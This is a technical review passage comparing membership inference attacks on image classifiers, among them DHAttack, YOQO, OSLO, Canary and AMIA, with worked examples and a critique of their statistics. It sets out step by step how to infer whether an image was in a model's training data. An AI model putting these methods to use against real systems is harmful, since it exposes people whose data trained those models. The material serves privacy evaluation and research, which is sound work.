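One way to guess how far a picture would lie from the boundary without training is to measure similar pictures on the same model. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* shifts the candidate by one pixel up, down, left and right, measures the boundary distance of each shifted copy, and subtracts the average:

relative distance = d(x) − average of d(x′) over the shifted copies x′.

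If the car's distance is 9 and its copies' distances are also about 9, its score is about zero. If the frog's distance is 4 and its copies' distances are 2, its score is 2, and the frog now ranks above the car. The attacker needs no shadow models but has to measure about five distances for each example instead of one.

The tests used only pictures that the target classified correctly, so the correctness baseline could do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary boundary distance had an AUROC of 63%. Searching for the boundary more carefully raised it to 64%, subtracting the neighbours' distances raised it to 67%, and doing both raised it to 72%. Subtracting the neighbours' distances helped more than the better search did. Each helped more when combined with the other, which makes sense because the difference between two badly measured distances is noisier than either distance.

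TPR at 1% FPR rose from 0.8% to 4.0%. At 0.1% FPR it rose from zero to 1.4%, or seven of the 500 member images in the test set. The test set also had only 500 non-members, so a limit of 0.1% allowed no false positives. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller, from 1.0% to 2.4% at 1% FPR.

The method assumes that a shifted copy behaves as the candidate itself would if the model had not trained on it. This is doubtful for a shift of one pixel, because a network that has memorised a picture will often recognise the shifted copy too, and many training recipes include such copies. The copies of a member then also lie far from the boundary, so the subtraction removes part of the signal. Choquette-Choo and colleagues had instead used shifted copies as more evidence about the candidate, which works only if membership affects the copies as well.

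Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) examined this problem in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, for targets that return confidence scores. They used an image generator to make variations of each candidate, then ran offline LiRA with the target's scores on those variations in place of the shadow models' scores. In one example, slight variations of a member got scores close to the member's own. Stronger variations got scores closer to those that models not trained on the member gave the original picture. The right amount of change depends on the picture, the model and whether the picture is a member, which is what the attacker is trying to find out. Rita and colleagues found no rule for choosing the amount in advance.

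On CIFAR-10, the best version found 85% of members at 0.1% FPR, compared with 97% for offline LiRA and 23% for an earlier method that also used a single model but did not calibrate for each picture. The figures are this high because the 500 test pictures were given wrong labels, which forced the models to memorise them, so the order of the three methods is more informative than the percentages. The best version also scored the variations on an early snapshot of the target, which an outsider would rarely have.

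### A fixed direction and many shadow models

Shadow models give a more direct estimate, because the attacker can measure the candidate itself on models that never trained on it. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this approach called DHAttack. It also avoids searching for the nearest part of the boundary, which takes many queries and is unreliable if stopped early. In one of the paper's examples, a non-member seemed farther from the boundary than a member after 500 queries (0.57 against 0.43), but much closer after 2,000 (0.12 against 0.39).

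DHAttack instead moves every picture towards the same reference image, which is plain white. It divides the way there into K equal steps, usually 30, and the picture after i steps is

x + (i/K)·(white − x).

The distance is the number of steps at which the model first gives a label other than the correct one. The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Query the target with 20,000 of the attacker's own images and record its labels.
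2. Train 256 shadow models on those images with the target's labels. The candidate is not among them.
3. Measure the candidate's distance towards white on every shadow model, and fit a Gaussian to the results.
4. Measure the same distance on the target. The score is the share of the Gaussian that lies below it.

This is offline LiRA with a distance in place of the rescaled confidence φ. Suppose a picture takes 12 steps on average in the shadow models, with a standard deviation of 3, and 18 steps in the target. Its step count in the target is two standard deviations above the value expected for a non-member, so it scores about 0.98. Another picture that takes 25 steps both in the target and on average in the shadow models scores 0.5, although it lies farther from the boundary.

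The attack checks the steps in order. Bisection would need fewer queries, but the label can change more than once along the line, and bisection might find any of those changes. White works well as a reference because it is unlike almost all candidates. If the reference were an ordinary car photograph, the attack could move many pictures of cars all the way to it without changing their label.

DHAttack's perturbation is adversarial only in a loose sense, since the attack doesn't compute the direction from a gradient or search for it. A black reference image worked about as well as a white one. Gradually blurring the picture, which requires no reference image, gave a higher TPR at 0.1% FPR than white on two of three networks, though a lower AUROC. So the attack does not need the shortest route to the boundary, as long as it takes the same route in every model. The number of shadow models mattered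 much more. When Li and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a single shadow model's distance, TPR at 0.1% FPR on a VGG network fell from 1.56% to 0.32%.

The next table compares DHAttack with the boundary attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues on three CIFAR-10 networks. The number of queries per candidate is in brackets.

| Target | DHAttack, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Boundary attack, TPR at 0.1% FPR | DHAttack, AUROC | Boundary attack, AUROC |
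|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.56% (30) | 0.19% (6,500) | 71.9 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-56 | 2.58% (50) | 0.17% (11,000) | 75.2 | 69.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.93% (50) | 0.18% (11,000) | 75.0 | 70.2 |

Each target had 10,000 non-members, so a 0.1% FPR means ten pictures wrongly flagged as members, enough for a reasonably steady estimate. At that rate, DHAttack found 8 to 16 times as many members as the boundary attack, with far fewer queries. It still missed about 97% or more of the members, on overfit networks that classified nearly all of their training pictures correctly but only 66% to 76% of new ones.

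The AUROCs are much closer, and on VGG-16 the boundary attack is slightly ahead. A known side effect of calibration may explain this. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that calibration lowers the scores of easy non-members but raises the scores of some non-members with a medium or high loss, which an uncalibrated attack would have correctly rejected. The same can happen with distances. If the target misclassifies a picture, the picture is probably a non-member, and its raw distance of zero puts it at the bottom of the ranking. But if most of the shadow models misclassify it too, zero is normal for that picture, and calibration moves it back towards the middle.

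The query counts leave out the 20,000 queries used to label the attacker's images. The attacker makes these only once, so with 1,000 candidates they add 20 queries per candidate. They are also largely optional, since TPR on VGG-16 fell only from 1.56% to 1.38% without them. Training 256 networks probably takes more resources than these queries. DHAttack was also much less impressive on data other than images. At 0.1% FPR it found 0.34% of members on shopping records and 0.33% on news articles, compared with 0.21% and 0.32% for the best earlier attacks. Li and colleagues suspect that such data have no good equivalent of a white image.

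Other researchers have started to compare their attacks with this method. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses a fixed-direction distance modelled on DHAttack as its label-only baseline.

### One query in the area that training changes

YOQO, the attack in *You Only Query Once* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), is based on the idea that adding a picture to the training set pushes the decision boundary away from that picture. Some nearby inputs therefore get the picture's label only from models that trained on it. Wu and colleagues call these inputs the improvement area. The attack checks how the target labels an input from this area, instead of measuring a distance on the target. In the earlier example, training moves the frog's boundary from 2 to 4, so an altered frog at distance 3 in the right direction lies in the improvement area. If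 the target labels it a frog, the original picture was probably a member.

To find such an input, the online form of the attack trains 16 pairs of shadow models. The two models in a pair have the same training data, except that one also has the candidate. Gradient descent then looks for the altered picture a that minimises

Σ L(f_in(a), y) + α · Σ L(f_out(a), y′),

where f_in and f_out are the models trained with and without the candidate, L is the loss and y the correct label. For each f_out, y′ is the wrong class to which that model gives the most confidence on the original picture. The first sum is small if models trained on the candidate give a the correct label, and the second is small if the other models give it the wrong one. The constant α, usually 2, sets the balance. The choice of y′ matters because training is most likely to move the boundary with the nearest competing class. With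 a random wrong class instead, the attack's accuracy fell from 82% to 75%.

The offline form uses no models trained on the candidate. It replaces the first sum with a penalty on the difference between *a* and the original picture, in the hope that an input close to a member will keep the member's label. Wen and colleagues had already optimised queries in a similar way for targets that return confidence scores.

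Against a small network trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, YOQO's online form was 81.7% accurate and its offline form 79.2%. The boundary attack reached 81.4% and the correctness baseline 67.9%. YOQO needed only one query to the target, compared with more than 20,000 for the boundary attack, but it required much more work on the attacker's own models. Results on larger networks were mixed. The online form was 12 points more accurate than the ℓ2 boundary attack on VGG-16 and five points less accurate on ResNet18.

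Wu and colleagues also tested pictures like the car, using the tenth that lay farthest from the boundary, with equal numbers of members and non-members. In the ℓ2 norm, the boundary attack was only 54% accurate on these, compared with 61% for YOQO's online form and 57% for its offline form. Although the test set had only 200 pictures, the result is what one would expect. YOQO does not treat a large distance as a sign of membership, but it gets little signal from easy pictures, because training on them hardly moves the boundary and leaves only a tiny improvement area for the perturbation to reach.

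YOQO seems to allow some trade-off between true and false positives, since in Wu and colleagues' experiments a larger α raises precision and lowers the share of members found. The attacker would have to compute a new query for each candidate at every setting of α, though, and it is unclear how low the FPR could go. Wu and colleagues say that no such trade-off is possible because YOQO outputs only a label. For that reason they report accuracy, and Peng and colleagues left YOQO out of their comparison. Li and colleagues list a TPR of 0.17% to 0.18% at 0.1% FPR for YOQO on CIFAR-10, but these figures are probably interpolations, because one label per candidate gives only one point on the ROC curve.

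### OSLO's algorithm

OSLO also sends the target a single altered picture, and it needs no models trained on the candidate. Peng and colleagues separate two claims that earlier work had conflated. Boundary attacks depend on members needing larger perturbations than non-members on average, while OSLO depends on the claim that any given picture would need a larger perturbation if it had been in the training set than if it had not.

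OSLO's method for choosing the size of the perturbation comes from work unrelated to privacy. In *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) wanted to fool an unknown model while changing each picture as little as possible. Earlier transfer attacks used the same perturbation bound r for every picture, although some pictures need a much larger one than others. Liu, Zhang and Zhang computed the perturbation on some of their models and used others to check whether it was large enough. The check is necessary because a perturbation can overfit the models that supplied its gradients.

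OSLO works like this:

1. Train a set of surrogate models on data like the target's, without the candidate. Use some as source models and the others as validation models.
2. Set r to 1/255 of the range of pixel values. Take gradient steps that raise the source models' loss on the correct label, and clip any change larger than r.
3. After each step, compute the validation models' confidence in the correct label. Stop as soon as it falls below a threshold τ.
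4. If it has not fallen that far by the end of the round, raise r by 1/255 and continue from the current picture, up to a maximum of 80/255.
5. Send the final picture to the target. If the target still gives the correct label, call the candidate a member. If not, call it a non-member.

The validation models serve the same purpose as the shadow models in offline LiRA. They never trained on the candidate, so they help estimate how much perturbation a model can withstand if it has not seen that picture. The car might need an r of 20/255 before their confidence falls below τ, and the frog only 4/255. If the target's confidence stays above τ under a perturbation that pushed theirs below it, a likely reason is that the target trained on the picture. The size of the perturbation alone is not evidence of membership, because it depends only on models that did not train on the picture.

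Peng and colleagues used three source models and nine validation models for CIFAR-10, and three and fifteen for CIFAR-100. None had the same architecture as the target. Each model took less than two hours to train on one GPU, so preparation takes much less computation than DHAttack's. The attacker needs suitable training data, and Peng and colleagues gave the surrogates 25,000 images, as many as the target had.

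The threshold τ controls how readily the attack labels a candidate a member. Peng and colleagues report these rates for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column is calculated from the rates, assuming that half of the candidates are members.

| Stop when | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| the validation models' label changes | 61.0% | 30.8% | 66% |
| their confidence is below 0.1 | 13.1% | 3.0% | 81% |
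| their confidence is below 0.01 | 7.8% | 0.9% | 90% |
| their confidence is below 0.001 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 96% |

A lower τ means a larger perturbation, which fewer members and non-members survive. Non-members drop out faster, so precision rises. When the perturbation stopped at the first change of label, nearly a third of non-members survived, because a perturbation that barely fools the validation models often fails to fool another model. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, the most cautious setting in the table would have a precision of about 20%.

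### How much OSLO gained

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet18 target, OSLO had a TPR of 18.9% at 1% FPR. The best of the five earlier label-only attacks that Peng and colleagues tested reached 2.7%. At 0.1% FPR, the figures were 6.7% and 0.3%.

The comparison at 0.1% FPR is much less certain than the one at 1%. The test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% means one false alarm, a non-member wrongly identified as a member. At that rate, OSLO found 67 members and the best earlier attack found three. One more false alarm would have doubled OSLO's FPR. With one false alarm in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from almost zero to about 0.56%. An FPR of 1% means ten false alarms, and the interval is roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. OSLO found seven times as many members at 1% FPR, and an error of that size could hardly account for the difference.

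The attacks also had different resources. The boundary attacks used up to 6,000 queries per candidate but needed no surrogate models or extra data, whereas OSLO had a dozen or more surrogates, trained on thousands of pictures like the target's. Some of OSLO's advantage might come from these surrogates and data rather than from choosing the perturbation separately for each picture.

In a further experiment that helps separate the two, Peng and colleagues removed the validation models and gave every CIFAR-10 picture the same perturbation bound. The precision is again calculated assuming that half of the candidates are members.

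| Bound for every picture | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 20.1% | 13% | 61% |
| 16/255 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 62% |
| 32/255 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

With a fixed perturbation size of 16/255, OSLO identified 2.3% of members at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1.4%. At 32/255, the perturbation made the model misclassify nearly every image, member or not, so the attack could no longer tell them apart. When validation models set the size for each image, with a τ of 0.01, the attack identified 7.8% of members at an FPR of 0.9%. Good surrogates are therefore not enough, and most of OSLO's advantage at low FPRs depends on fitting the perturbation size to each image. This comparison is the clearest evidence for per-example calibration because most of the attack stayed the same.

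The other details mattered less. Peng and colleagues tried six ways of making perturbations transfer better, such as randomly resizing the picture or averaging gradients over shifted copies, and found no significant differences. Sending the target several pictures made with different values of τ, and requiring the candidate to survive all of them, did not help much either, because a picture that survives the largest perturbation usually survives the smaller ones. Using more validation models did help the attack reach lower false positive rates, since a perturbation that has to fool more models ends up larger.

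It is hard to say whether OSLO or DHAttack is better, because Li and colleagues did not include OSLO in their comparison and the two teams attacked different networks. On CIFAR-10, OSLO found 5.0% of members at a false positive rate of 0.2%, while DHAttack found between 1.6% and 2.9% at 0.1%. OSLO's target also had better test accuracy, at 83%, which usually makes membership harder to detect. These figures favour OSLO, but its false positive rate is based on only two false positives, and DHAttack's on ten.

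### When the perturbation fails to transfer

OSLO labels a candidate a member if the perturbation fails to make the target misclassify it. The perturbation can fail because the target was trained on the candidate, but also because the target is more robust than the surrogates in general, because it learned from somewhat different data, or because models disagree on the picture for no particular reason. If the perturbation reaches the maximum of 80/255 before the validation models' confidence falls below τ, the algorithm sends the picture to the target anyway, without confirmation that the perturbation is strong enough.

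The false positive rate is therefore the rate at which perturbations fail to transfer to the target on non-members. A false positive rate of 1% requires them to succeed on 99% of non-members, which is very demanding for a transfer attack. Making the perturbation too strong does less harm to the attacker. If it also works on members, the attack misses them, but it does not wrongly flag any non-members.

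Peng and colleagues suggest choosing τ using known non-members. For an FPR of 5%, the attacker lowers τ until 95% of the perturbations fool the target. This would expose a general mismatch between the target and the surrogates, but it takes queries that aren't counted in the term "one-shot". To be 95% confident that the FPR is below 0.1%, an attacker would have to fool the target on about 3,000 known non-members in a row. Those examples would also have to resemble the real candidates, because a rate measured on typical pictures is a poor guide to the rate on unusual ones.

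Skipping the check can cause many errors. Against an adversarially trained target, more than half of the non-members kept their labels under perturbations from ordinary surrogates. DHAttack would probably work better than OSLO on a target that is more robust on all examples. Its distances and scores would rise for both members and non-members, but the attacker could still rank the candidates and adjust the threshold. OSLO returns one label per candidate, so its attacker would have to start again with a lower τ or train surrogates closer to the target.

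## Queries optimised to tell apart models trained with and without an example

OSLO uses only a single label from the target model, so the perturbation has to be almost exactly the right strength. An attacker who can also see confidence scores has more room for error, and can run LiRA on a copy of the candidate perturbed to separate the scores of models trained with it from those of models trained without it.

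### A worked example

Suppose the shadow models trained with a candidate have a mean φ (rescaled confidence) of 4 on it, and those trained without it have a mean of 3. The attacker finds a small perturbation that lowers the first mean to 3 and the second to 0.5. The standard deviation is 1 throughout.

| | Original candidate | Perturbed candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean φ, trained with the candidate | 4 | 3 |
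| Mean φ, trained without it | 3 | 0.5 |
| The target's φ | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 2 | about 29 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 9% | 57% |

When both curves have the same standard deviation σ, the likelihood ratio is

ratio = exp([(φ − μ_out)² − (φ − μ_in)²] / 2σ²),

where μ_in and μ_out are the means with and without the candidate. For the original image the exponent is (1.2² − 0.2²)/2 = 0.7, and for the perturbed one it is (2.6² − 0.1²)/2 = 3.4. An attacker who started with even odds would be 67% sure of membership after the original query and 97% sure after the perturbed one. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, the figures would be 2% and 23%.

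The last row of the table comes from a formula that Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) give in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*:

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + |μ_in − μ_out|/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. At 1% FPR, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so a gap of one standard deviation gives Φ(−1.33), or 9%, and a gap of 2.5 gives Φ(0.17), or 57%.

The perturbation lowers the confidence of both groups of models. A typical model trained with the candidate example falls from 98% to 95%, and a typical model trained without it falls from 95% to 62%. Because the second drop is much larger, the attacker can tell the two groups apart more easily.

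The gain also depends on the standard deviation. If the perturbation doubled it to 2, the TPR would rise only to 14%, even with the same distance between the means. The target must also respond to the perturbed image as the shadow models do. A perturbation that exploits quirks of the shadow models could perfectly separate those trained with and without the example, yet reveal nothing about whether the target was trained on the example.

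### The Canary attack

Wen and colleagues call their optimised query a canary. To find one, Wen and colleagues look for an altered image x′ that minimises

(1/n) Σ −log f_in(x′) + (1/m) Σ −log(1 − f_out(x′)),

where f_in(x′) and f_out(x′) are the confidences that the n shadow models trained with the candidate and the m trained without it give to its correct label. The first sum is small when the models trained with the candidate are confident, and the second is small when the others are not. With the typical confidences from the worked example, the perturbation lowers the total from about 3.1 to 1.0.

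The paper's sentence introducing this formula states the goal backwards, as high losses on the models trained with the candidate and low losses on the rest. The formula is the version that makes sense. A query with the reversed losses could in principle separate the models too, but it would first have to cancel the extra confidence that comes from training on the candidate.

The main difficulty is that the query can overfit to the shadow models, which serve as the training data when the attacker adjusts the pixel values of one image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to adjust, while Wen and colleagues used 64 shadow models and the original LiRA experiments used at most 256.

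In a linear approximation, a small change Δ to the image alters model j's output by g_j·Δ, where g_j is the gradient of that output with respect to the image. An attacker who wants a particular output from each of 64 models therefore has 64 equations in 3,072 unknowns, which almost always have a solution. They would have one even if the attacker had divided the models into two groups at random, so separating the shadow models is no evidence that a query detects membership.

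Wen and colleagues ran into this problem. When they let the search change the image freely, they easily found queries that separated the shadow models perfectly, but other models responded to those queries with random confidences. They reduced the overfitting by keeping the query close to the candidate and by using only a few models at a time:

1. Start from the candidate, or from the candidate plus a little noise.
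2. Pick two shadow models trained with the candidate and two trained without it.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective on these four models and take a step that lowers it.
4. Clip any change larger than the perturbation bound r, and keep the pixel values valid.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 40 steps in all.
6. Make ten queries this way, run the likelihood test on each, and average the scores.

The bound r was 2 for CIFAR images and 6 for handwritten digits, apparently on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, a bound of 1 was slightly worse than 2, and the attack weakened quickly above 2. Loosening the bound steadily improved the objective on the shadow models, so the weaker results above 2 must come from overfitting to those models. Using two models of each kind per step instead of 32 raised TPR at 1% FPR by about two percentage points and took far less memory.

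Even with these measures, the queries still overfitted. They separated the shadow models perfectly but found only 22% of CIFAR-10 members at 1% FPR. Wen and colleagues appear to fit LiRA's curves to the same shadow models, which would place the curves too far apart. This would have little effect on the TPR at a fixed FPR, which depends mostly on how the candidates rank, but an attacker who took a ratio of 29 at face value would be overconfident. Fitting the curves to shadow models not used in the optimisation would avoid this, much as OSLO's validation models do.

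Wen and colleagues tried six objectives and got the best results by raising or lowering the logit of the correct class, which is the network's raw score before conversion to a confidence. Attacks using this objective found 22.0% of members at 1% FPR, compared with 19.9% for the formula above and 17.8% for ordinary LiRA. Optimising φ, the quantity that the likelihood test uses, gave 20.0%. The paper's headline result is the best of the six, so a little of its lead may be due to chance.

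The perturbation's direction was essential. Random noise within the same bound found 17.9% of members, practically the same as LiRA.

### What Canary adds to LiRA

LiRA is a demanding baseline because, according to Jebreel and Sánchez, it is widely regarded as the best attack on confidence scores at very low FPRs. The next table gives TPR at 1% FPR for both attacks. In every row, the target and shadow models have the same architecture.

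| Target | Online LiRA | Online Canary | Offline LiRA | Offline Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 17.8% | 22.0% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 17.1% | 19.3% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 20.5% | 20.9% | 9.8% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 16.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 53.9% | 56.8% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Handwritten digits, small ResNet | 4.0% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

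Canary did better in all twelve comparisons, but the online gains are modest. By the TPR formula, the largest, on the wide ResNet, corresponds to the gap between the curves growing from about 1.4 to 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 1 to 2.5 in the worked example. The online AUROC never rose by more than two points.

Each run tested 5,000 candidates, so a 1% FPR meant about 25 false alarms. The figures are averages over five runs with different targets. Under those conditions, a gain of four points is unlikely to be chance. The online gains on VGG-16 and ConvMixer are less than half a point and could be noise, since the paper does not report how much results varied between runs.

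Wen and colleagues expected Canary to work best on architectures whose decision boundaries are similar from one training run to the next, because a query optimised on the shadow models should then also work on the target. The CIFAR-10 rows are ordered from the most reproducible architecture to the least. The online gains roughly follow that order, at 4.1, 2.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points, but the offline gains do not, as the largest is on VGG-16.

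The offline form drops the first sum from the objective, so, like OSLO, it only lowers the confidence of models trained without the candidate. But Canary uses the same bound for every image, and the fitted curve accounts for how far each image's confidence normally falls.

Part of the offline gain may come from a weak baseline. Offline LiRA's AUROC on VGG-16 was 50.0, which is chance level and lower than even the correctness baseline would normally score. Canary raised it to 65.6. Carlini and colleagues define the offline score as 1 − Pr[Z > φ], which is high only when the target's confidence is unusually high. Wen and colleagues print it as 1 − p(φ), and elsewhere in their paper p is the probability density. If their code also used the density, unusually low confidence would have counted as a sign of membership too, but this may just be loose notation.

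An attacker can strengthen an offline attack without optimising its queries. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) estimates the missing "with" curve from shadow models' behaviour on their own training data, so the attacker needs no models trained on the candidate. Another option is to send more unoptimised queries, such as shifted copies. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) tested this with LiRA and a newer attack called RMIA. In the offline setting, going from one query to 50 quadrupled RMIA's TPR at zero FPR but did not raise LiRA's AUROC. According to Jebreel and colleagues, RMIA with only one to four reference models detects members about as well as LiRA. Canary's lead over LiRA therefore doesn't show that optimised queries beat the best attack that doesn't use them.

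Canary takes more computation than sending shifted copies, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Optimising ten queries for 40 steps each on four models takes 1,600 gradient computations per candidate, or 8 million for 5,000 candidates. Training one network on 25,000 images for 100 epochs takes 2.5 million, so the optimisation adds roughly as much computation as training three more shadow models, when the attacker already has 64. Wen and colleagues expect the optimisation to be harder for text and tabular data, where an attacker cannot change the values by tiny amounts.

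### Why the absolute figures may be too high

Wen and colleagues trained each model on a random half of the same 50,000 images. Jälkö and colleagues show that this common procedure exaggerates leakage. Models trained on random halves of one pool share many images, so their outputs vary less than those of models trained on independent data, which makes the bell curves too narrow.

Classical sampling theory gives a rough estimate of the effect. When each training set holds half of the pool, the variance due to sampling is only half what it should be, so the gap between the curves looks √2 times too wide in standard deviations. Correcting the worked example would lower its TPRs from 9% and 57% to 5% and 29%. This is close to a worst case, because some of the variance comes from randomness in training, which sharing data does not reduce. On one of their datasets, Jälkö and colleagues found that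 the simple correction underestimated leakage.

A separate problem is that researchers usually pool the scores of all candidates and apply a single threshold, so the FPR is only an average over candidates. If the attacker in the worked example claims membership whenever the ratio exceeds 20, a non-member produces a false alarm 0.02% of the time with the original query and 0.7% with the perturbed one. A pooled FPR of 1% can therefore hide much higher rates for some candidates. Jälkö and colleagues found that pooling LiRA's scores also overstated the average TPR.

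Both problems affect LiRA as well as Canary, so they cast more doubt on the percentages than on the ranking of the two attacks. They might still distort the size of Canary's lead, because the perturbation widens the gap more for some images than for others.

### AMIA and E-AMIA

Ali and colleagues developed a similar attack, AMIA, and describe it in *Adv-MIA* (2023), a version of their paper with a different title. It works on a batch of candidates, 200 in their experiments:

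1. Draw a set of training images, and split the candidates at random into two halves.
2. Train one shadow model on the images plus the first half, and another on the same images plus the second half.
3. Repeat this 50 times. Each candidate is then in the training set of 50 shadow models and absent from that of 50 others.
4. For each candidate, find a perturbation Δ within the bound r that minimises the average of φ_out(x + Δ) − φ_in(x + Δ) over the 50 pairs.
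5. Fit the two curves to the shadow models' φ on the perturbed candidate, query the target with it, and compute the likelihood ratio.

In the worked example, the quantity in step 4 falls from −1 to −2.5. Ali and colleagues use the iterated gradient-sign method as the optimiser and set the bound r to 0.02, which is about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack worked best at this bound among the several they tried.

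AMIA makes one query per candidate, uses all the shadow models at every step, and optimises φ. In Wen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, Canary did better with more queries, smaller batches of shadow models, a tighter bound on the perturbation and a different objective. AMIA's perturbations probably overfit the shadow models more than Canary's do, but no experiment compares the two attacks directly.

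E-AMIA adds an idea from EMIA, an attack that Ye, Maddi and colleagues published in 2022. EMIA trains its shadow models without the candidate, but replaces the true labels of their training images with the target's outputs, so the shadow models imitate that particular target. The rest of EMIA is the same as offline LiRA. E-AMIA labels the images from step 1 with the target's outputs and otherwise follows AMIA.

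Du and colleagues explain why imitation should help, using the law of total variance. If z is a shadow model's output on the candidate and o is what the attacker has seen of the target, then

Var(z) = E[Var(z | o)] + Var(E[z | o]).

The last term cannot be negative, so on average z varies less among models that match what the attacker has seen, and the narrower curves that result are easier to tell apart.

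Ali and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 and two simpler datasets of small greyscale images: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains items of clothing. The target was a small convolutional network. At 1% FPR, the TPRs were:

| Dataset | Offline LiRA | EMIA | EMIA with noisy copies | AMIA | E-AMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
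| MNIST | 2% | 0% | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6% | 0% | 3% | 4% | 12% |

Ali and colleagues state most of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST figures directly. The others can be calculated from their "running TPR average", the mean TPR over all FPRs up to a limit. With about 100 non-members, the only FPRs up to 1% are 0% and 1%, so the TPR at 1% is twice the running average minus the TPR at 0%.

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that CIFAR-10 is an exception, where offline LiRA did slightly better than AMIA. When they varied the number of shadow models on CIFAR-10, offline LiRA was clearly ahead at every setting except 50, where AMIA was slightly ahead on the running average. They attribute this to the target model's overfitting.

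For the noisy-copies column, Ali and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the candidate several times, ran EMIA's test on each copy, and averaged the results. On Fashion-MNIST, this found 8% of members without any optimised perturbation, as many as E-AMIA and more than AMIA.

### How much 200 candidates can show

With about 100 members and 100 non-members, each percentage point in the table represents one image. A TPR of 6% at 1% FPR means the attack found six members while wrongly flagging one non-member. The 95% confidence interval for the true TPR is 2.2% to 12.6% for that result, 3.5% to 15.2% for the 8% result, and 0% to 3.6% for a result of 0%.

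The threshold is also uncertain, because one false alarm among 100 non-members is compatible with a true FPR anywhere between 0.03% and 5.4%. At 5.4%, an attack that guessed at random would find about five members on average.

One calculation can account for both kinds of uncertainty. If all the candidates were ranked by random scores and one false alarm were allowed, at least six members would rank above the second-highest non-member about 6% of the time, and at least eight would about 1.7% of the time. AMIA's result on Fashion-MNIST is therefore weak evidence that it works at all, and E-AMIA's is somewhat stronger evidence. AMIA's MNIST result is stronger than it looks, because the attack found its six members before the first false alarm, which random scores would achieve only 1.4% of the time. These probabilities do not account for the number of attacks, variants and bounds that Ali and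 colleagues tried on the same data, which made a lucky result more likely.

E-AMIA's 12% on CIFAR-10 is very unlikely to be luck (the probability is about 0.1%), but that target model leaks a lot. E-AMIA's lead over offline LiRA is less certain, because the confidence interval for its 12% runs from 6.4% to 20.0% and overlaps widely with the interval for offline LiRA's 6%.

Results also varied from run to run. Offline LiRA did surprisingly well on MNIST with 20 shadow models, but Ali and colleagues could not reproduce this and treated it as an outlier. A TPR based on half a dozen images could also be an outlier.

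The running TPR average over all FPRs is practically the AUROC, which uses every candidate. On Fashion-MNIST it was 48.6 for AMIA and 48.5 for offline LiRA, give or take about eight points, so neither attack ranked members above non-members overall. E-AMIA's best result was 58.4, on MNIST.

AMIA's AUROC of 57.5 on CIFAR-10 suggests that something went wrong. The target had 96.7% training and 64.6% test accuracy, so the correctness baseline would score about 66. Wen and colleagues' online LiRA scored 74.4 on a network with 92% test accuracy, which should have been harder to attack. One possible reason for AMIA's low score is that Ali and colleagues trained the shadow models on half as much data as the target, so the fitted curves may not have suited it. The paper's formulas also fit the curves to the perturbed candidate, while its step-by-step listing fits them to the original. If the code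 followed the listing, it compared the target's output on the perturbed image with the shadow models' outputs on the original.

The formula for the offline score may have weakened the baselines too. Ali and colleagues print it as Wen and colleagues do, with p where Carlini and colleagues have a tail probability. EMIA found no members at any FPR up to 3% on any of the three datasets, even though it had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 65.5. A score that treated very low confidence as a sign of membership could produce that pattern by ranking misclassified non-members at the top. However, Ye and colleagues had also found EMIA weak at low FPRs, so the formula may not be the cause.

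### The missing comparison with online LiRA

AMIA differs from offline LiRA in two ways. It uses shadow models trained on the candidate, and it perturbs the candidate. Online LiRA also uses such models but doesn't perturb the candidate, so comparing it with AMIA would isolate the effect of the perturbation. Ali and colleagues don't report that comparison in either version of their paper. They explain that online LiRA would have required 10,000 shadow models per dataset, 50 for each of the 200 candidates.

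That figure is right only if each candidate needs its own models. But Carlini and colleagues trained every shadow model on a random half of the data, so each one serves as a "with" model for some candidates and a "without" model for the rest, and the same set works for all candidates. Wen and colleagues tested 5,000 candidates with 64 models in this way. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model. At that speed, 10,000 models would take six weeks, while 100 would take ten hours.

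Ali and colleagues had already trained the models they needed for a comparison with online LiRA. AMIA halves the candidates, which is a version of the same sharing scheme, and AMIA with a perturbation of zero is very close to online LiRA. They could have run the comparison by sending the unperturbed candidates to the 100 existing shadow models and the target.

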